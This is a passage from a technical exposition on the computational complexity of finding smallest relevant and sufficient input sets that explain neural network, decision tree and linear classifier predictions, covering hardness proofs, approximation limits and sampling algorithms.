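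Wäldchen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.4 that, for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether a Boolean circuit and an input have a δ-relevant set with at most k members. Their 2019 preprint had proved this only for δ of at least 1/2. Completeness means that the problem belongs to NP^PP and that every problem in NP^PP reduces to it. Membership in NP^PP is easier to prove. The set itself is the short proof, and checking it becomes a PP problem after a small change to the circuit that turns "at least δ" into "more than 1/2".

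Littman and colleagues note that NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with P and NP and allows more and more alternations between "for some" and "for all". A polynomial-time algorithm for the exact problem would therefore make every problem in the hierarchy solvable in polynomial time, not only SAT.

### From E-Maj-Sat to relevant sets

Wäldchen and colleagues prove hardness by removing three differences between E-Maj-Sat and the relevant-set problem, one at a time. First, one chooses values for variables in E-Maj-Sat, but chooses which inputs to hold fixed in the relevant-set problem. Second, the choice in E-Maj-Sat is limited to a given group of variables, while any input can be part of a relevant set. Third, the threshold is "more than 1/2" in E-Maj-Sat and "at least δ" for relevant sets.

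They begin by turning a choice of values into a choice of inputs. Write the formula as F(u, r), where u stands for the k variables whose values one may choose and r for the others. Each variable uᵢ gets a twin vᵢ, and the input to be explained sets every uᵢ to 0 and every vᵢ to 1. Fixing uᵢ now stands for choosing the value 0, and fixing vᵢ for choosing 1. The free twin is random, however, and may disagree with the fixed one. An extra input t neutralises these cases:

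Φ₁ = F(u, r) XOR ( (u ≠ v) AND t ),

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two arguments is 1. If all twins agree, Φ₁ equals F. If any pair disagrees, the coin toss t reverses the value of F half the time, so the output is 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Let A be the condition that the chosen inputs keep their values. Then

P(Φ₁ = 1 | A) = 1/2 + ( P(F = 1 | A, u = v) − 1/2 ) · P(u = v | A).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when the twins can agree and F is true for more than half of the fill-ins in which they do. (The 2021 proof prints the last factor without the condition A, and Koriche and colleagues give it with the condition. The argument needs only that the factor is positive.)

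For example, take F = (a OR b) AND (a OR c) with k = 1, so that only the value of a is open to choice. With a = 1, every assignment to b and c satisfies F, and with a = 0 only one in four does. With u for a and v for its twin, the formula above gives these probabilities:

| Held fixed | Value chosen for a | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 3/8 |
| v | 1 | 3/4 |
| neither | none | 9/16 |
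| both | contradictory | 1/2 |

Fixing both twins forces them to disagree, so the probability never exceeds 1/2. Fixing neither gives the average of 3/8 and 3/4. The same holds for every pair in every formula, so if leaving a pair free gives a probability above 1/2, fixing one of the twins does too. Any set that gives a probability above 1/2 can therefore be extended until it contains exactly one twin of each pair, and such a set defines an assignment that answers E-Maj-Sat.

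So far, only the twins are eligible to be fixed. To allow any input to be fixed, the proof has to make fixing the others useless. It replaces each of the others by the XOR of three copies, which remains a fair coin toss unless all three copies are fixed. It also gives each eligible input a guard, a new input with value 1, and the output can be 1 only if every eligible input has its original value or its guard is 1. If neither the input nor its guard is fixed, a random fill-in meets this requirement for that pair with probability 3/4. Three such pairs lower the probability of output 1 to at most (3/4)³ = 27/64, which is below 1/2, so the set can leave at most two pairs untouched. Since the set may contain only as many inputs as there are eligible inputs, at most two of its members can be copies, too few to control an XOR of three. Fixing a guard instead of its partner just leaves the partner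 free.

Koriche and colleagues give a shorter proof. They replace each ineligible input by the XOR of k + 1 copies, where k is now the largest permitted set size. No permitted set can determine the value of such an XOR, so the guards are unnecessary. They use this to extend the hardness result for the exact problem to sparse linear explanations, a richer kind that assigns weights to at most k inputs and holds only the weighted sum constant instead of each value.

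The last step changes the threshold from "more than 1/2" to "at least δ". For δ above 1/2, the proof combines the classifier by OR with a function Π of new inputs. If the classifier outputs 1 with probability p and Π outputs 1 with probability π, the combination outputs 1 with probability p + (1 − p)π. Since p is always a multiple of 2^(−d), there is a small gap between 1/2 and the next possible value of p. We can therefore choose π so that δ lies between the combination's probabilities for these two values of p.

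For example, with d = 10 and δ = 0.9, π must be at least 0.79961 and below 0.8. An OR of six ANDs on separate groups of 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 new inputs has π = 0.79970. A classifier with p = 1/2 then reaches 0.89985, just below δ, and one with p = 1/2 + 1/1,024 reaches 0.90005, just above it. In general, the number of new inputs grows only as d². For lower thresholds, an AND replaces the OR.

Relevance concerns the probability of keeping the prediction, while the steps above concern the probability of output 1, so the classifier must output 1 on the input being explained. A large AND of further inputs, like the padding in the approximation proof, ensures this. The AND is true too rarely in random fill-ins to affect the comparison with δ.

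The exact problem is therefore as hard as E-Maj-Sat, but the proof relies on extremely small differences in probability. Once a set contains one twin from each of k pairs, all the twins agree with probability 2^(−k), so the probability that Φ₁ outputs 1 is within 2^(−k−1) of 1/2. For k = 50, the difference is less than 10^(−15).

### Sampling with a margin

When the margin γ is greater than 0, an algorithm for the yes/no problem only has to distinguish cases where some set of at most k inputs is δ-relevant from cases where no set of at most k inputs is even (δ − γ)-relevant.

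Wäldchen and colleagues show that random sampling can now check a given set. Their test draws

n = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉

random fill-ins and accepts the set if the share that keeps the prediction is at least δ − γ/2, the midpoint between the two thresholds. For γ = 0.1, this takes 220 draws. With δ = 0.9, the test accepts a set if at least 187 of the 220 fill-ins keep the prediction.

The test can reject a δ-relevant set only if the observed share falls more than γ/2 below the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent samples strays from its expected value, limits the chance of this to

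e^(−nγ²/2) ≤ 1/3.

The same bound applies to accepting a set whose true probability is below δ − γ. The error falls quickly with more draws, and ⌈2 ln(1/β)/γ²⌉ draws are enough to reduce it to β. With γ = 0.1, for example, 2,764 draws are enough for an error rate of one in a million.

The number of draws depends strongly on the margin γ, but not on the number of inputs or the size of the network. At γ = 0.01 the basic test needs 21,973 draws, and at γ = 2^(−100) it would need more than 2^201, far more than the 2^100 fill-ins for 100 free inputs. Sampling therefore can't replace exact counting when γ = 0.

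The margin moves the yes/no problem from NP^PP down to NP^BPP, in which the subroutine solves BPP problems instead of PP problems. Many complexity theorists believe that BPP equals P. If so, NP^BPP equals NP, and the yes/no problem is of the same kind as SAT.

### The search that remains

A fast test for one set is of limited use when there are too many sets to test. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and more than 10^22 sets of ten pixels, which is too many for any computer to test at 220 draws per set.

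An algorithm might avoid most of these tests by using the results of earlier ones, but those results are of little help for the networks from the approximation proof. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, each with its own set of copies. The set for a satisfying assignment keeps the prediction with probability at least δ. The set for any other assignment keeps it with probability at most about 1 − δ (0.1 when δ = 0.9), whether the assignment violates one clause or a hundred.

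Wäldchen and colleagues point out that fill-ins can be counted exactly and efficiently for some kinds of classifier, such as binary decision diagrams, but that this alone does not make the smallest set easy to approximate.

Koriche and colleagues face the same division when they compute explanations in practice. They avoid the conditional probability by minimising the fidelity error, which is a quarter of the average squared difference between a linear explanation and the network's output on samples drawn near the input. The probability that the prediction changes is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times this error, where k is the number of weighted inputs and σ controls how closely the samples cluster around the input. With k = 5, the multiplier is 32 for coin-toss fill-ins (σ = 0), 4.8 for σ = 1 and 1.3 for σ = 3.

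The fidelity error is easy to estimate by sampling, but choosing the best k inputs is still NP-hard, because sparse regression is a special case. Koriche and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that, for an explanation of a given size, guarantees a bound on its error relative to the best fidelity error. This is compatible with the theorem on approximation because the guarantee concerns fidelity error, and a set can be highly relevant even if every linear explanation built on it fits the network badly elsewhere.

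### Testing every small set

The margin allows a slight improvement on the trivial answer of all d inputs. For a fixed constant c, such as 2, an algorithm can test every set of at most c inputs by sampling, smallest sets first. It returns the size of the first set that passes, counting the empty set as size 1, or d if none passes. An elementary proof shows that this algorithm has approximation factor d/(c + 1) with high probability.

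Let M be the number of sets to test, which is at most (d + 1)^c. If each test uses

n = ⌈2 ln(3M) / γ²⌉

fresh draws, it errs with probability at most 1/(3M), so all M tests are correct with probability at least 2/3. There are then two possible outcomes:

- Some set passes. The first to do so is (δ − γ)-relevant, and no smaller set is δ-relevant, since it would have passed earlier. The returned size is therefore a correct answer for the problem with a margin.
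- No set passes. Every δ-relevant set then has at least c + 1 members, so the smallest size k* is at least c + 1. The returned size d is at most d/(c + 1) times k*.

The algorithm evaluates the network M · n times. For constant c and γ, this grows roughly like d^c · log d, which is polynomial. For an image with 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, the costs are as follows:

| c | Sets to test | Draws per set | Network evaluations | Approximation factor |
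|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 1,553 | 1.2 million | 392 |
| 2 | 307,721 | 2,748 | 846 million | 261 |
| 3 | 80,315,705 | 3,861 | 310 billion | 196 |

Each increase in c requires a few hundred times more work for only a modest improvement. To reach a factor of d^(1−α), c would have to grow like d^α, and the number of sets would no longer be polynomial.

The algorithm is most useful when a tiny explanation exists. If two pixels are enough to make a prediction 90 percent certain, the algorithm with γ = 0.1 and c = 2 will probably find a set of at most two pixels that makes the prediction at least 80 percent certain. If no set of up to c inputs passes, the user learns only that any δ-relevant set probably has more than c inputs.

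### Why greedy search can fail

Practical methods usually build a set step by step instead of testing all sets of a given size. Because relevance is not monotone, this can go wrong. Take the classifier a OR NOT b on the input (1, 1), where the output is 1:

| Held fixed | Fill-ins that keep the output at 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| b | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| a | 2 of 2 | 1 |
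| a and b | 1 of 1 | 1 |

Holding b = 1 fixed makes an output of 1 less likely, because it excludes the fill-ins with b = 0, which all give an output of 1.

This can cause the one-at-a-time deletion procedure that works for sufficient sets to miss a deletion. At δ = 3/4, the procedure can't delete a first, because fixing b alone gives a probability of only 1/2. It can delete b, and then it can delete a, because the empty set reaches 3/4. A single pass in the order a, b would miss this last deletion. For sufficient sets, a single pass is enough, because an input that can't be deleted at one step can't become deletable later.

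Returning to earlier inputs doesn't always help. The three-bit example by Arenas and colleagues, in which deletion stops at the full set, extends to any number of bits. Let the classifier output 0 if exactly one of its d bits is 0, and 1 otherwise, and let the input be all ones. If m bits are free, m of the 2^m fill-ins change the prediction, so the probability of keeping it is 1 − m/2^m. With d = 20, freeing one bit lowers the probability to 1/2, but freeing all 20 gives 0.99998. At δ = 0.9, the procedure therefore can't delete any bit and returns all 20, although the empty set is relevant. Its approximation factor on this classifier is d, no better than that of the trivial answer.

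Arenas and colleagues identify a class of models for which deletion works again. A model is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 in the input never changes its output from 1 to 0. Suppose such a model outputs 1. Freeing an input whose value is 0 can then only raise the probability of keeping the prediction, and freeing an input whose value is 1 can only lower it. If a relevant set isn't irreducible, it therefore always contains some single input that the procedure can delete. The result is an irreducible set, though not necessarily a smallest one. (Bassan and colleagues study a different kind of monotonicity, which concerns the measure of a set's quality rather than the model.)

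Starting from the empty set and adding the most helpful input at each step has its own weakness: some inputs help only in combination. Consider the classifier

(a = b) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND v₁₈)

on the input of 20 ones. Fixing a and b guarantees the output, but fixing only one of them changes nothing. Fixing any of the other inputs raises the probability very slightly. A greedy algorithm with exact probabilities therefore keeps choosing among v₁ to v₁₈, and at δ = 0.9 it needs all 18 of them, nine times as many as necessary. In this example, fixing more inputs never lowers the probability, so non-monotonicity is not to blame.

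The anchors method by Ribeiro and colleagues uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. Koriche and colleagues point out that this search has no approximation guarantee. The method controls the estimated probability but not the size of the set.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) pursue a weaker goal in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*. They look for locally minimal sets, which are relevant sets that stop being relevant if any single input is removed. The full set in the 20-bit example is locally minimal but not irreducible. In their experiments on simpler models, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, most locally minimal sets were also irreducible, so cases like the 20-bit example may be uncommon for these models.

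*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) combines deletion with approximate counting. Its algorithm makes one test per input and divides the permitted error probability equally among the tests, so with high probability the final set falls short of the required threshold by at most a chosen tolerance. The algorithm uses a heuristic based on random sampling to choose which inputs to try deleting first, which in practice leads to smaller sets. The guarantee covers the probability of keeping the prediction but does not limit how much larger the set can be than the smallest one.

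### Small changes in the threshold

Even an algorithm that always found a smallest set could give unstable explanations, because of the sensitivity to δ that Wäldchen and colleagues warn about. A classifier with four inputs a, b, c and h shows how this happens. If a = 1, it outputs 1 when an odd number of the other three inputs are 1. If a = 0, it outputs 1 only when all three are 1. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the probabilities are:

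| Held fixed | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 5/16 |
| a | 1/2 |
| b, c or h alone | 3/8 |
| any two inputs | 1/2 |
| a and two others | 1/2 |
| b, c and h | 1 |

The only smallest set is {a} at δ = 0.5 and {b, c, h} at δ = 0.51, so raising δ by 0.01 replaces the explanation with one that is three times as large and shares no inputs with it. The jump can also occur at higher thresholds. For example, joining the classifier by OR to one more input, whose actual value is 0, moves the jump from δ = 0.5 to δ = 0.75.

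A margin does not remove this instability. With δ = 0.51 and γ = 0.02, the relaxed threshold is 0.49, and 1, 2 and 3 are all correct sizes. One algorithm may return {a} and another {b, c, h}, and both satisfy the definition. In their 2019 preprint, Wäldchen and colleagues call the choice of δ "somewhat arbitrary" and use this to argue that nobody needs exact thresholds. But if the choice is arbitrary, a user who computes a smallest set at only one threshold may also miss an entirely different explanation just above it.

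## Sets that must guarantee the prediction in every case

At δ = 1, a set qualifies only if no values of the free inputs can change the prediction. The two main theorems by Wäldchen and colleagues do not cover this case, partly because checking a set no longer involves counting. A single choice of free values that changes the prediction is enough to reject the set. The strict case belongs to a different complexity class, and its strongest approximation results come from older research on simplifying logical formulas.

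### "There is a set such that for all fill-ins"

The yes/no question for sufficient sets contains two quantifiers. For a classifier Φ, an input x and a number k, it asks whether

there is a set S with at most k inputs such that, for all y that agree with x on S, Φ(y) = Φ(x).

The class Σ2p consists of the yes/no problems where the answer is yes exactly when there is a u such that, for all v, a polynomial-time check succeeds. The 2 is the number of quantifiers, and Σ means that "there is" comes first. NP problems have only the "there is" quantifier, and coNP problems have only "for all", so every "no" in coNP has a short proof. Σ2p contains both classes and is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

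Checking a single set is a coNP problem, because a fill-in that changes the prediction is a short proof that the set is not sufficient. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* shows that this check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. The check is hard because it can require deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable. If a formula F is false on some input x, the empty set is sufficient for F and x exactly when F is false on every input. Barceló and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a sufficient set with at most k inputs exists is Σ2p-complete. Their hardness results hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

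The strict question therefore probably lies between the two versions with δ below 1 in difficulty. It is no harder than the version with exact probabilities, since NP^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. The version with a probability margin is in NP^BPP, which many theorists believe equals NP.

Assuming P ≠ NP is enough to rule out polynomial-time algorithms for Σ2p-hard problems. If P were equal to NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could handle the "for all" part, leaving an NP problem that a polynomial-time algorithm could also solve.

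Even an algorithm that could call a perfect verifier, a program that decides in one step whether any values of the free inputs can change the prediction, probably couldn't solve a Σ2p-complete problem in polynomial time. If it could, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, meaning that all the higher classes would equal Σ2p. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

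### A short proof that excludes the factor d^(1−α)

For approximation, the strict case has a much simpler hardness proof than the probabilistic one. Take a formula F with n variables, and replace each variable by the XOR of m new inputs. The classifier Φ outputs 1 when F is false, and the input x consists of zeros only. If F is true on this input, it is satisfiable and there is nothing left to decide. Otherwise Φ(x) = 1, and there are two cases:

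- If F is unsatisfiable, Φ always outputs 1. The empty set is sufficient, and the smallest size counts as 1.
- If F is satisfiable, any set with fewer than m inputs leaves at least one input free in every XOR. Each variable can then still take both values, so some fill-in satisfies F and changes the prediction. Every sufficient set therefore has at least m members.

The classifier has d = nm inputs. An algorithm with approximation factor d^(1−α) returns a set of at most d^(1−α) inputs in the first case and at least m in the second, so it decides SAT whenever d^(1−α) < m. This holds if m is greater than n^((1−α)/α), which is polynomial in n. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the factor d^(1−α) for any constant α between 0 and 1 for sufficient sets either.

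The instances are also far smaller than those for random fill-ins. For a formula with 100 variables and α = 1/2, 101 inputs per variable, or 10,100 in total, are enough because the square root of 10,100 is about 100.5, just below 101. The probabilistic construction needed about four million inputs at the same α.

All the difficulty in this proof comes from checking whether a set guarantees the prediction. With a perfect verifier, we could decide each instance by testing only the empty set. With random fill-ins and a margin, sampling makes the check easy, but searching for a small set remains hard. To find out whether the search is also hard at δ = 1, we need instances that stay hard even with a perfect verifier.

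### Shortest implicants

Such instances come from Shortest Implicant Core, a problem about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of terms, and each term is an AND of literals, which are variables or negated variables. An implicant is a set of literals that, when all are true, makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. Given a DNF formula, an implicant C of it and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some subset of C with at most k literals is still an implicant. Schaefer and Umans (2002) define it in *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, a catalogue of problems at the second level of the hierarchy and above.

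The problem is Σ2p-complete, and approximating it to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is Σ2p-hard for every constant ε above 0, where n is the number of literal occurrences in the formula. Returning C itself achieves a factor of at most n, so there is little room for improvement. Schaefer and Umans list the same hardness factor for the shortest implicant of a Boolean circuit, where any literals are allowed and no C is given.

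Hardness for the factor n^(1−ε) was proved in two steps, though later papers often credit it to Christopher Umans's 1999 paper on Σ2p minimisation problems. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, explain that the 1999 paper proved hardness for factors of the form n^δ, where δ is some positive constant unrelated to the threshold for relevant sets. Its main tool was the disperser, a sparse graph between two groups of nodes in which the neighbours of any large enough subset of the first group include almost all of the second. Better dispersers, published in 2007, raised the exponent to 1 − ε.

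The proof starts from the standard Σ2p-complete problem of deciding whether some values of the variables x make a formula true for all values of the variables y. It encodes the assignment to x in a larger group of variables and produces a DNF formula with an implicant C. If such values of x exist, C contains an implicant with at most k literals; otherwise, every implicant inside C has more than n^(1−ε) · k literals.

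### From implicants to networks

A literal set that makes a formula true in every case is the same thing as a sufficient set for the output 1. One difference remains: Shortest Implicant Core allows only literals from C, while a sufficient set may contain any input. Consider the formula

(a AND b) OR (NOT w)

with C = {a, b}, on the input a = b = 1, w = 0. Neither a nor b is enough alone, so the shortest implicant inside C has two literals. But fixing w = 0 guarantees the output with one input.

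Barceló and colleagues remove this shortcut by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside C, writing one version of the formula for each copy, and joining the versions with AND. A set of at most k inputs contains none of the copies used in at least one version, so its members from C alone must guarantee that version is true. In the example, with three copies of w, {a, b} is still sufficient, but a set without a or b now needs all three copies.

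Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use this construction to carry Umans's factor over to networks. An approximation algorithm receives no number k, but c + 1 copies are enough if C has c literals, because C itself is sufficient and no smallest set can be larger. With v variables in the formula, the network then has

d = v + c(v − c)

inputs, which can be more than a quarter of v². For v = 1,000 and c = 500, for example, d is 251,000. An algorithm with factor √d could overshoot by a factor of 501 on this network, which would permit the useless answer C. Bassan and colleagues therefore prove Σ2p-hardness only for the factor d^(1/2−ε).

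The exponent 1/2 is a product of the copying, and a more economical construction avoids it. Instead of giving each outside variable its own copies, let the outside variables share a pool of new inputs, with each variable equal to the XOR of some of them. The shortcut disappears if fixing any c of the new inputs still leaves every combination of values possible for the outside variables. For two outside variables and c = 1, three new inputs do this:

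w₁ = z₁ XOR z₂, and w₂ = z₂ XOR z₃.

Whichever of the three we fix, w₁ and w₂ can still take all four combinations of values. Copying would need four inputs.

In general, combining any of these XORs with each other must leave more than c inputs uncancelled. Linear error-correcting codes have this property, and known explicit codes need a pool of at most a constant times v inputs. The network then has d inputs, with d proportional to v, and its smallest sufficient set is exactly as large as the shortest implicant inside C. Since v is at most n, an algorithm that approximates the smallest sufficient set within a factor of d^(1−α) would approximate the shortest implicant within a factor smaller than n^(1−ε), once ε is smaller than α and n is large enough.

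Approximating the smallest sufficient set to within a factor of d^(1−α) is therefore Σ2p-hard for every constant α above 0. Even an algorithm with a perfect verifier can't achieve this factor in polynomial time unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Robust, probabilistic and baseline sufficiency

The factor d^(1/2−ε) comes from a theorem about three notions of sufficiency, which differ in the values the free inputs may take. Robust sufficiency requires the prediction to hold for all values of the free inputs, or for all values within some distance of x. Probabilistic sufficiency corresponds to δ-relevant sets. Baseline sufficiency requires only that the prediction stays the same when each free input is replaced by one fixed value, such as black for a pixel.

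Bassan and colleagues prove the following for ReLU networks (they write n for the number of inputs d):

| Notion | Fill-ins that matter | Exact yes/no question | Factor, for every ε > 0 | Hardness of that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | all allowed values | Σ2p-complete | d^(1/2−ε) | Σ2p-hard |
| Probabilistic | random values | NP^PP-hard | d^(1−ε) | NP-hard |
| Baseline | one fixed value per input | NP-complete | d^(1−ε) | NP-hard |

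The appendix restates the theorem with d^(1/2−ε) for the probabilistic and baseline notions too. This appears to be a mistake, since the lemmas after it give d^(1−ε) for both, as the main text does.

The robust results also hold when inputs can be any real number. For each input z, the proof adds neurons that compute | |z − 1/2| − 1/2 |, which is 0 if z is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The modified network keeps its original prediction whenever one of these values is positive. Only fill-ins made of zeros and ones can change the prediction, so the sufficient sets are the same as with binary inputs.

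The proof that the real-valued question is still in Σ2p needs a short certificate that a bad fill-in exists. The fill-in's own digits could go on forever, so the certificate instead records which ReLU neurons are active. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a bad fill-in.

A robustly sufficient set is also sufficient for every baseline and every distribution within the allowed range. The smallest set that is sufficient for such a baseline is therefore never larger than the smallest robustly sufficient set, and it may be much smaller. For example, if the network makes the same prediction for the baseline as for x, the empty set is sufficient for that baseline.

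Confusing these notions can lead to a wrong complexity class. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys such results and lists the problem of finding smallest sufficient sets for ReLU networks as Σ2p-complete. Its text describes the strict notion, but its formula sets every input outside the set to a default value, which is the baseline notion, and for that the problem is only NP-complete. Artelt and colleagues also see an urgent need to study how well such explanations can be approximated, although the theorems of 2021 and 2025 already answer much of this question for networks.

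### A clique is not a small set

The baseline part of the theorem is correct, but its published proof has a gap. The proof reduces from Max-Clique, the problem of finding the largest group of vertices in a graph where every two are joined by an edge. The size of this group is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε) on graphs with n vertices, for every constant ε > 0.

The reduction gives the network one input per vertex. The network outputs 1 unless two unconnected vertices both have the value 1. The input x is all zeros and the baseline is all ones, so freeing an input changes its value from 0 to 1. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the vertices outside it form a clique, and the smallest sufficient set contains every vertex outside a largest clique.

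This proves that finding the smallest set exactly is NP-hard, but not that the smallest set is as hard to approximate as the largest clique. Suppose two graphs each have 1,000 vertices, and their largest cliques have 100 and 2 vertices. The clique sizes differ by a factor of 50, but the smallest sufficient sets have 900 and 998 members, a factor of only 1.11.

For these networks, a simple algorithm even guarantees a sufficient set at most twice the smallest size. It repeatedly picks two unconnected vertices that are not yet in the set and adds both. No two pairs overlap, and every sufficient set must contain at least one vertex from each pair, so even the smallest has at least half as many vertices as the algorithm's set. The algorithm's set is a vertex cover of the graph whose edges are the missing connections.

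Padding inputs repair the proof. Bassan and colleagues show that the exact baseline question is NP-complete by joining a formula with one AND of all its variables. If we give the AND its own inputs instead, the classifier becomes

F(a₁, …, aₙ) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND vₘ),

with x all ones and the baseline all zeros. If F is satisfiable, fixing the variables that a satisfying assignment sets to 1 keeps the prediction, and this takes at most n inputs. If F is unsatisfiable, only the padding can keep the prediction, so all m padding inputs are necessary. Any m above (2n)^(1/α) makes the gap large enough to exclude the factor d^(1−α).

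This proof is the same as the one for random fill-ins, but without the randomness. Free inputs are now certain to become 0, so each variable needs only one input. For three variables and α = 1/2, 37 padding inputs are enough, which makes d 40, compared with a d of 918 in the random case. An algorithm with factor √40 returns at most 18 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 37 if it isn't.

### Irreducible sets are easier

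Finding a smallest sufficient set is intractable even with a perfect verifier, so many methods compute an irreducible one instead. The one-at-a-time deletion procedure finds such a set in a single pass of d verifier checks.

Without a verifier, irreducible sets are also hard to find. In the short proof above, the only irreducible set for an unsatisfiable formula is the empty set, while every irreducible set for a satisfiable formula has at least m members. A polynomial-time algorithm for finding irreducible sets would therefore decide SAT.

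The size of the resulting set depends on the order of the deletions. For the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND xd) on the all-ones input, a procedure that deletes x1 first returns the other d − 1 inputs, although x1 alone would guarantee the prediction.

No classifier gives a worse ratio. If the deletion procedure returns all d inputs, no smaller set is sufficient, so its answer is optimal. Its approximation factor is therefore exactly d − 1 for d ≥ 2, barely better than the factor of d obtained by always returning every input.

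In this example, a random order would almost always succeed, since only the orders that begin with x1 fail. For some other classifiers, a random order usually fails. Suppose the output is 1 if ten particular inputs are all 1, or if at least 500 of another 1,000 inputs are 1. On the input of all ones, the ten inputs form the smallest sufficient set. The procedure keeps them only if it frees 501 of the other inputs before it tries to free any of the ten, which happens in about 0.1 percent of random orders. Otherwise it returns 500 inputs, 50 times as many as necessary.

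Some order always leads to a smallest set, because one can first try removing every input outside that set. The remaining difficulty is finding such an order. If a polynomial-time rule always chose an order good enough to achieve the factor d^(1−α), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, even if the rule had access to a perfect verifier at every step.

Testing every set of up to c inputs gives an approximation factor of d/(c + 1), as it did with sampling. With a verifier, this takes roughly d^c checks, requires no margin and has no chance of error.

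Irreducible and smallest sets also differ in the logic needed to define them. In *EXPLAINER*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) study languages for asking questions about classifiers. An earlier language, FOIL, can express that one set of fixed inputs contains another, which is enough to define irreducible sets. Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL query can define the smallest sufficient sets, even for decision trees. Their new language therefore adds a relation that compares the sizes of two sets of fixed inputs.

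### Are strict guarantees worth having?

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that strict guarantees are too rigid for inputs with many components, such as images. Their main example is the adversarial patch, a small region of an image that someone can manipulate to change a classifier's prediction. If patches work almost anywhere, a sufficient set has to cover large parts of the image, even when the object behind the original prediction is small.

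The minimum size of a sufficient set depends on how robust the attack is. The set must include at least one pixel from every region that can change the prediction, but it may be small if fixing one pixel is enough to stop an attack. Suppose instead that an attacker can change the prediction by controlling any 512 of the 1,024 pixels in any patch of 32 by 32. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 49 such patches side by side. A sufficient set must leave at most 511 pixels free in each, so it has at least 25,137 members, more than half the image. This would be true of a photograph of a ship or of a distant bird, and the set would tell the user little about either.

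A strict guarantee also covers many fill-ins that look nothing like real data. Bassan and colleagues point out that combining the fixed part of one input with other values can produce inputs unlike the training data, and that the network's behaviour on them can be misleading about which parts of the original input matter. Strict guarantees are especially vulnerable to this problem because a single unrealistic fill-in can disqualify a set. Bassan and colleagues propose training networks to output a small set along with each prediction.

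The main argument for sufficient sets is that they don't require choosing a probability distribution. A set that is δ-relevant for one distribution of the free inputs may not be for another, while a sufficient set remains sufficient for all of them. Sufficient sets also require no threshold, so they avoid the jumps between thresholds that make δ-relevant sets unstable.

Strict guarantees matter most where a single failure could do serious harm. With 100 free binary inputs, a set that keeps the prediction with probability 0.999 can still fail on more than 10^27 of the ways to fill them in. Such failures are rare when coin tosses set the free inputs, but an attacker or an unusual situation could still bring one about. Bassan and colleagues say the strict notion is particularly useful in safety-critical systems.

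A common compromise is to guarantee the prediction only for values within a certain distance of x. If each pixel may change only slightly, the remaining pixels can no longer be filled in with a brightly coloured patch, and much smaller sets can be sufficient. However, the user has to choose the distance. A small distance also doesn't make the computation easier in the worst case, because a network's first layer can magnify tiny deviations from x until they cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

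## Decision trees and linear models

For neural networks, it is hard to compute how often a given set of inputs keeps the prediction, and also hard to choose among the possible sets. Decision trees make only the first task easy. For linear models, choosing a set is easy, and computing how often it keeps the prediction is hard only if the answer must be exact. So whether a simpler model removes the hardness depends on the model and on the guarantee the user wants.

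### Counting fill-ins in a tree

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one component at a time. Each inner node tests one component and has one branch for the value 0 and another for 1. No path tests the same component twice. The leaf at the end of the path gives the output.

To check a set S, we can go through the leaves of the tree. If the path to a leaf contradicts a fixed input, no fill-in reaches that leaf. Otherwise, a random fill-in reaches it with probability 2^(−u), where u is the number of free inputs on the path. We then add up these probabilities for all leaves that give the original prediction, which gives the exact probability that S keeps that prediction. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree, so we need neither sampling nor a probability margin for trees.

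Checking whether a given set of inputs is δ-relevant is easy for decision trees, so deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is in NP instead of NP^PP. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, for every fixed δ above 0, including δ = 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds smallest δ-relevant sets for trees unless P = NP.

### Strict guarantees allow a logarithmic factor

For sufficient sets, a simple algorithm comes close to the smallest size. Call a leaf "opposing" if its output differs from the prediction for x. To reach an opposing leaf, at least one input must differ from its value in x, and we can list all such inputs for each leaf. If S contains at least one input from every list, no fill-in can reach an opposing leaf, so S is sufficient. Otherwise, all the inputs on some list are free, and some fill-in reaches that list's leaf.

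The smallest sufficient set is therefore the smallest set that contains at least one input from every list. Finding it is the hitting set problem, another form of Set Cover. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the input that appears on the most lists from which no input has been chosen yet. With W opposing leaves, it returns a set at most 1 + ln W times as large as the smallest. For 1,000 opposing leaves, this factor is below 8, no matter how many inputs the tree has.

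Arenas and colleagues point out that the known limits on approximating Set Cover also apply to decision trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm.

For networks, the problem is in a harder complexity class with a strict guarantee than with random fill-in and a margin, while for trees the strict guarantee makes it easier. If the set for a tree may fail on a small share of the fill-ins, the lists no longer describe the problem, and the logarithmic approximation factor is lost.

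### Why the SAT proof fails for trees

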